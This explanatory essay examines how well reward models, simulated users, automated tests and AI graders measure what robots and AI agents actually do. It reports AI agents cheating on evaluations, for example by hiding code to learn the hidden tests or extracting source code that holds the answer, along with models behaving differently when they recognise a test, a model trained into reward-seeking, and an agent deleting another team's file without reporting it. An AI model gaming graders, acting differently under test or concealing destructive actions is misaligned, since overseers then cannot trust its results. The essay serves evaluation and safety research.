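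Newer reward models learn from many robots and tasks. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that take a video of a whole attempt and score its final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Most robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations, so they had to create failures. They paired some videos with different instructions, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. When trained without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on human-checked videos rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The larger model, RoboReward-8B, had an error of 0.67, compared with 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics.

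*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that also scores an attempt while it is under way. The model takes eight video frames and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed by each one. In training, the progress target for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of one half even if the robot has only hovered until then. Failed attempts have no such targets, but the model can still learn from them by picking the better of two videos. A separate output estimates the probability that the task is complete. Some training examples pair a video with the wrong instruction and set the progress target to 0, so that the model learns to use the instruction.

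### Checking visual rewards against the simulator

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. If it failed and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, they counted a wrong-object failure. They trained the same starting policy with several rewards and ran the resulting policies from the same 512 starting states. They then ran some of them on a real robot arm without further training, in 120 trials per row of the table.

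| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not run | not run |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

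In the simulator, training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have thought the training was going well.

Robometer also looked accurate before training by the usual measure, ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing). Its ROC-AUC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.85. But it was only 0.54 for successes against wrong-drawer failures, compared with about 0.91 for successes against all other failures. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of all failures (0.17 · 0.54 + 0.83 · 0.91 ≈ 0.85). *TOPReward* (2026) reports an ROC-AUC on 279 robot recordings of 0.930 for Robometer and 0.965 for a method that uses a general model's token probabilities, with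 no reward training. These overall figures don't show how either grader scores a robot that does the right thing to the wrong object.

The wrong-drawer failures increased because they scored far above the failures in which the robot achieved little. When training maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, the best policy has a known form:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share · average of e^(reward/τ) over that outcome.

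Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, which leaves an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt gets the average score for its outcome and τ is 0.5, a value picked to give a realistic amount of change, the three weights are 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. With weak optimisation, a bad outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it scores lower than success.

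Developers can test for this before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, score every attempt with the candidate reward and compare the average scores for each outcome. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. Luo and colleagues applied the test in nine studies, and its predictions were correct in all nine, though only seven were made before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer gave stacks of the decoy an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, and training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, where the test predicted no problem, the rate fell from 18% to zero.

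The last row of the table shows a remedy. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's state, puts back every object that the instruction doesn't name and renders the images again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show almost no change. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and training with this reward worked about as well as training with the simulator's own record. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

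Both the test and the remedy address a failure that someone had already defined. They wouldn't reveal, for instance, that the policy had learned to slam the right drawer.

### What replaces the simulator's record on a real robot

The simulator overestimated the real robot's success rate for every policy in the table. It was a better guide to the difference between rewards, which is encouraging for developers who use simulators to choose a reward, although the real trials covered only one task. On the real robot, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14 percentage points more often than those trained on task completion (95% interval 4 to 25).

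Real hardware doesn't record the true state, so people have to label the outcomes, usually by watching. Lee and colleagues compared human rewards with AI rewards by training a policy on a real robot arm. Each training run had 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so a person supplying the rewards had to judge at least 86 attempts per run. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
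|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the experiment separates the two AI graders more clearly than it separates RoboReward from a person. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is 3.1 standard errors on the first task and 2.5 on the second, while the person's lead over RoboReward is only 1.7 and 0.9. The person graded pass or fail, whereas the models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the rewards differed in more than accuracy. In the same paper's simulations, learned progress scores trained policies faster than a learned pass/fail reward did. The table counts only successes, so it doesn't show whether RoboReward also taught the robot to handle the wrong objects, as it did in the drawer simulation.

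Gemini made some simple errors, such as giving 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When asked to describe the video of the first attempt, it said the gripper closed around the handle and pulled the box, but the video didn't clearly show either action.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them real. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing scores 0.5. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62, below the 0.675 of the general model it was built from. Specialised training made all five specialised failure detectors at least slightly worse than their base models on this mixture of sources.

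The false-positive rate can't be worked out from balanced accuracy, because a strict grader and a lenient one can have the same score. But one FailBench source consists of 30 scripted kitchen failures, so any attempt there that a model grades as a success is a false positive. The table combines these results with one from *CriticHack*, which used the same success threshold as Robometer's own training procedure, 0.6. Where the table gives a range, the two figures come from separate evaluations with different settings.

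| Grader | Kind of failure | Share wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Kitchen tasks, real robot | 27–37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kitchen tasks, real robot | 43–60% |
| RoboReward-8B | Kitchen tasks, real robot | 100% |
| Robometer | Wrong drawer, simulated | 89% |

Robometer passed only 73% of the true successes in the drawer simulation, so its success test favoured the wrong drawer. These rates are for particular kinds of failure and don't carry over to others. Passing few failures also isn't enough to show that a detector is reliable. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised detector, passed none of the kitchen failures, but on another source it also rejected 28 of 30 successes.

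The share of reported successes that are false is not the same as the false-positive rate. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a simulator's record showed that 238 of 500 reported successes on one task were false, as were 159 of 500 on another.

Many errors in FailBench came from details that the camera hardly shows. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on physical contact, such as inserting a peg fully into a hole. In one attempt, a bunch of grapes seemed to be inside the gripper from one camera, but two others showed it still on the table. Gemma had all three views and answered "success". Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points, but its assembly score was still 0.59.

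Sensors could supply some of the missing information. Four FailBench sources recorded force or sound, though the tested models received only images and instructions. A position sensor on each drawer would have distinguished the drawers in *CriticHack* more reliably than a camera. But every drawer that mattered would need its own sensor, and these sensors wouldn't detect a broken plate.

Finally, a real robot needs somebody or something to reset the scene after every attempt. A simulator can repeat a starting state exactly, so researchers can see how the outcome from that state changes with training. In one set of five drawer runs, 302 earlier failures became successes after training, while 189 became wrong-drawer failures. On real hardware, small differences in starting positions make such comparisons less reliable. The remedy from *CriticHack* would also be impractical on hardware, because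 someone would have to push the wrong drawer shut and film the scene again before the grader could score it. The researchers avoided this by training in simulation and using the real robot only for testing.

Simulated video is still useful for comparing graders. In FailBench, model rankings on simulated and real attempts had a correlation of 0.95, and the simulated attempts were only about 1.3 points easier. However, only two sources were simulated. The gaps between models were also smaller on the simulated attempts, so a developer who chose a grader based on simulated video could miss differences that matter on real video.

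### Simulated users

An agent that works with people needs a user to talk to during training and testing, and developers usually have another language model play that user. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop, one model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. The agent looks up and changes records, and then a program compares the final database with the expected one.

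In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks with the same agent, then compared them with 31 language models in that role. The models were too cooperative and too uniform. They gave all the details at the start, expressed little real uncertainty and, when the agent made a mistake, tended to change course instead of objecting.

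To measure the difference, the researchers compared how often people and models did various things. If H is the human rate for some behaviour and M the model's rate, the similarity is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

If 20% of people's messages ask for clarification and only 5% of the model's do, the similarity is 40. The overall index averages four groups of such behaviours with two other measures, one for the agent's success rate and one for the ratings customers give afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

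The index can be misleading for someone who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. Zhou and colleagues measured the error in success rates by grouping tasks by difficulty and averaging the gap between the agent's success with simulated customers and with human ones. The gap was 9.6 percentage points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17.2 with GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 had the higher index (73.5 against 71.2). The gap between different groups of people was 8.1 points, so on this measure GPT-4o was nearly as good a stand-in as another group of people, despite talking quite differently. The measure doesn't include the direction of the gap, but the researchers report that the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones.

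Simulated customers were less useful as judges of quality. In surveys about the same conversations, the models gave uniformly more positive ratings than people, who expressed dissatisfaction. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale. The database check could not replace human ratings either, because its results were largely unrelated to the quality people perceived. For example, it can't distinguish a well-explained refusal from one that left the customer confused.

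The human customers were paid volunteers acting from written instructions, with no real flights at stake, so real customers may differ from the simulated ones even more than these volunteers did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also cites earlier work in which tests with simulated users estimated agents' performance poorly and hid differences between demographic groups.

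Unrealistic simulated customers could affect training more than they affect a test score. If every simulated customer gives the booking number, dates and budget in the first message, the agent gets no reward for asking for them, and training may remove the habit. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, also trains on feedback from its real users, partly because people are hard to simulate.

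### Automatic tests are graders too

For a coding agent, the simulated machine can be almost identical to the real one, because an isolated computer runs the same software. The check on the outcome is usually the weaker part of the simulation. Somebody has to write the tests, so they can accept incorrect code or reject correct code, as an AI grader can, even though they seem more objective.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent has to fix each bug without seeing the tests that check the fix. OpenAI helped build the set in 2024, with three experts reviewing each problem to remove unfair ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed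 each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that the bug report didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In 26 problems, the tests were too broad. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other faults that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had miscellaneous flaws.

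The 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only the problems that were hardest for a strong model. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Auditing hard problems is suited to finding tests that reject good work. It is less suited to finding tests that accept bad work, because those would mostly be on problems that models appear to solve, which the audit left out.

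A narrow test can also reward the wrong ability. If a model has seen the original fix in its training data, it may remember the required name and pass a test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the bug report didn't mention, along with the software version that introduced it. If a developer used such a test as a reward, GRPO would reinforce answers that relied on memory and treat other correct fixes as failures.

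OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken as well.

### When the agent cheats the test

Tests that accept bad work can distort a measurement even more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected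 answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the time horizon is the task length at which success drops to 50%, how cheating is counted determines whether these tasks fall within the horizon or beyond it. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

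METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for a test of what a model achieves within the rules. But the 11.3 hours may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, or overestimate it if METR missed some of the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

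If the same tests supplied the reward in training, any cheating they didn't detect would count as success. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, but notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. The model also reasoned about the test environment, so it may behave differently in real use.

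## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

A developer who tests an agent and sees few failures usually expects few failures with customers too. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tasks and conditions in the test resemble those in use.
2. The agent behaves the same way in a test as in use.
3. The test is large enough to show failures that are rare but serious.
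4. So the agent will fail in use about as often as it failed in the test.

Two leading developers found in 2026 that their tests had not predicted some of their models' behaviour in use. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. Both companies then built tests for the failures they had seen, which will help if the same failures return.

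A test can also differ from use in ways that seem unrelated to the task, such as whether the agent works alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating continued on new problems with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen no submissions. A developer who tests agents one at a time would miss this effect and could badly underestimate cheating in a team.

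### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from records of use can make it resemble use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues do this at OpenAI using recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if someone sent the old model three messages about a tax question, the new model receives all three, along with the old model's first two replies, and answers the third.

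A grader then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how common it will be after release. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

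The simulation was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model gave a better forecast in 9 of 20 categories, and the simulation was no better than that assumption on average by the measure chosen in advance. Predicted and actual rates across three releases had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but probably in large part because some faults are always far more common than others. The simulation did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 categories.

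The method would also have revealed a new kind of reward hacking before release, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers' automated audit finds this behaviour in the simulated conversations. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single, fairly common fault, and they ran the audit retrospectively.

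Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment, so that the users' requests were real and only the simulated surroundings could differ from deployment. Those surroundings caused most of the large errors. Without their effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

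This is a bigger problem for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation. The team used another language model to simulate those results for OpenAI employees' coding tasks. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the rate was 11.6%. A more capable model might still notice the difference.

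The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for them. Outside researchers don't have these private records. Forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those using recent private data.

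### Evaluation awareness

Even a realistic task poorly predicts behaviour in use if the agent can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently in tests. Recognising that one is being tested is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI distinguishes this from metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task presents. An agent that reasons "the checker probably looks only at the output file" is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

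Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 in three ways. In the first, a separate copy of the model read a finished conversation and said whether it came from a test. In the other two, monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
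|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

When asked, the model almost always recognised conventional tests, often from details such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". But it may not have recognised them while working, and recognising them may not have changed what it did. The other two columns come closer to measuring this, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down.

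The simulated conversations looked much like real ones. This is not very surprising, because they were real conversations up to the last reply, and in this comparison the same model wrote the last reply in both the simulated and the real conversations.

According to Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware of the tests or just less likely to mention them. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra, so the decline has not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

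Evaluation awareness can bias a test in either direction. An agent may behave better when it recognises a test, which is the usual worry, or worse if it has learned to chase scores. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test. If it cheats on 1% of tasks when it recognises a test and on 10% otherwise, the measured cheating rate is 1.9% and the rate in use is 10%. If the 1% and 10% are swapped, the measured rate is 9.1% and the rate in use is 1%.

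### A model trained in flawed environments

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately produced such a model in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026) by training a version of Claude Opus in the worst environments they could find. The tasks were often malformed or impossible, and the way to get a reward was to cheat. The researchers then compared the result with the ordinary Opus.

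The bad behaviour spread to other graded tasks, where the model hacked, cheated and gamed benchmarks. But on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary Opus. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. However, when the researchers told the model that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible in its environment, they could get it to do the things it had refused.

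For a model like this, the test result depends heavily on how much the test looks like grading. A developer who tried only ordinary requests might approve it, while one who used only benchmarks might conclude it was dangerous everywhere. How often it misbehaves in use would depend on how often real work looks graded. A coding task with tests to pass may look graded, but a request for a recipe doesn't.

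An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), found much wider effects. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about reward hacks and trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to hack, and also cooperated with malicious actors and attempted sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. Both studies give a reason not to infer an agent's behaviour from a chat test, although their findings differ on how far the misbehaviour extends.

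The difference may depend on how a model interprets cheating during training. In work on emergent misalignment (2025), a team including Owain Evans trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became immoral in general. For example, it suggested that a bored user take expired medicines. This did not happen when the user asked for insecure code for a security class. A model that treats hacking as what a training exercise calls for may likewise not carry that behaviour into other situations. Nobody has established that this explains the Anthropic results.

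How far reward hacking spreads also varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that training on some exploits made GPT-OSS models more likely to use new ones whether or not anyone asked them to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that caused minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. All the tasks in that experiment were synthetic and similarly structured, so the increase may be larger than it would be in varied real work.

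The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* that ordinary use is safer than test results suggest. On this view, quick habits, such as an irritating style, carry over from graded training into ordinary use, but long plans to achieve a goal don't. The evidence is mostly everyday experience with two recent models, and one person's experience would be unlikely to include a rare but serious failure.

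### Giving two copies opposite beliefs about the grader

When a grader rewards good work, a model that pursues high scores behaves just like one that pursues the intended objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026), distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. The researchers call behaviour that depends on such beliefs "reward-seeking". In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data shows that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

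Models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so the researchers instil the beliefs by finetuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They use invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treat the claim as true. One copy of the model reads that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then get the same programming tasks, and the result is

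grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − share when the developer prefers them.

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies follow the developer, the gap is negative. Reading about comprehensions might also make a model write more of them, but that would affect both copies about equally and so largely cancel out of the gap.

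The team applied this to several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The model's beliefs about the grader also affected its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't complete its task without it. A late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader than an early checkpoint's did. The same was true in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. A model like the late checkpoint could score well on honesty but stop behaving honestly if it came to believe that graders reward something else, or that nobody was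 grading.

The researchers checked the measure on models whose habits were already known. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three versions of that model to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the authority each version was trained to please. The researchers used four coding tests and claim this complete pattern only for that one.

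The post does not give the number of test runs behind each gap. Its o3 results cover only checkpoints from before safety training, so they don't show how reward-seeking the released version was. A companion post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, links to the invented documents, so others can try the method on open models.

The result also depends on how firmly the model believes the documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent wider misbehaviour after training on hackable coding problems. A large grader gap is fairly good evidence of reward-seeking, but a small one could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to convince it.

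### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a test resembles use perfectly and the agent treats both alike. A clean result still leaves room for rare failures. If each task has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean test would occur less than 5% of the time. The rate 3/n is therefore an upper limit with 95% confidence.

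| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

An agent that completes a thousand trials without failing could still fail 3,000 times a day in a deployment where it handles a million tasks daily. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

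The limit is often weaker than one would expect from the number of trials, because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. If an agent never fails in 25 scenarios, each run a thousand times, that is strong evidence about those 25. But if they are a random sample of the situations in which the agent will work, the results are still consistent with it failing in up to 11% of those situations.

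The trials also have to give the agent an opportunity to fail. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model made no attempt to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If every task offered an opportunity to do so, the upper limit on the rate of attempts would be about one in 18,000. If only 1,000 did, it would be one in 333.

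Undetected failures further weaken the upper limit that a test with no observed failures places on the failure rate. If a grader catches a share s of failures, the limit after n runs rises from 3/n to 3/(n·s), so missing half of them doubles it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces this problem by planting exploits whose use a program can detect automatically, but the program detects only the planted exploits.

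Developers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose 1% of conversations account for almost all serious failures. If developers test 100,000 of these conversations and find no serious failures, that puts an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate within the group and 0.00003%, or about one in 3.3 million, on the overall rate. A random sample would need 10 million conversations to give the same overall limit. The calculation doesn't hold if serious failures also occur in conversations that nobody considered risky.

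### What a reward-hacking rate means

In late 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for 20 models in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* also gives the results for the Claude, Grok and Gemini Flash models in this table.

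| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, achieves a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

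The differences at the extremes are far too large to be noise, so a developer choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash for similar work has good reason to expect less cheating from Astra. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% is much less informative, because with 25 scenarios, a difference of 7.5 percentage points in a single scenario could produce it.

None of these rates is a forecast for use. That would be

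rate in use = Σ (share of tasks of each kind) · (cheating rate on that kind),

and Gray Swan's average gives all 25 scenarios equal weight. A rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats on 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. For a customer whose work consists entirely of that kind of task, the relevant rate would be 20%. In the other direction, a model with a rate of 62.8% would cheat on only about 0.6% of all tasks if one task in a hundred gave it an opportunity like those in the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for customers to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

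Measured rates of cheating also depend on the definition of cheating and the kind of task. The UK's AI Security Institute counts any action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited as cheating, and on its cybersecurity tests it found attempts to cheat in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

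Evaluation awareness could also affect the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, but OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in it than in its predecessor, so some of its restraint may be specific to tests. A model like the one Qi and colleagues trained would instead look worse in the ranking than in ordinary use. Comparing each model's rate in the original scenarios with its rate in less test-like versions would help to show which is happening.

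Public complaints can't show how often agents reward-hack in use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint or how many hacks users never noticed.

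## Feedback from real users and its errors

Besides complaints, a company that runs a coding agent can see which edits its customers keep, what they type next and whether they come back. None of these signals is the intended objective, but they come from people with real work to finish, which no simulated environment can offer.

### Signals that users leave behind

Some feedback is explicit, such as a star rating or a written complaint. Most is implicit, meaning that developers infer satisfaction from what the user does next. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two implicit signals used at Cursor. Keep Rate is the fraction of the agent's proposed code that remains in the user's project after a fixed time. If an agent proposes 200 lines, of which 170 remain after a day and 120 after a month, its Keep Rate is 85% at one day and 60% at one month. The other signal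 is a language model's judgment of whether the agent succeeded, based on the user's reply. A request for the next feature suggests success, and a pasted error report suggests failure.

| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps an edit | The code works | The user never checked it |
| The user reverts an edit | The code was wrong | The user no longer wants the feature |
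| Complaint or dissatisfied reply | Something went wrong | Other dissatisfied users left in silence |
| Rating or emoji reaction | The answer was good | The answer was flattering |
| Task outcome, such as a program that runs | The work functions | The program runs but has a security flaw |
| Expert audit of a random sample | The work meets a written standard | Experts see very little of the traffic |

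Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, recommends looking for consistent movement across several signals instead of optimising any one of them. This works when the signals have different weaknesses. For example, a user who keeps bad code without checking it may paste an error report the next day. It works less well when one fault improves several signals at once, as flattery might improve ratings, return visits and conversation length.

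### Delay, missing data and selection

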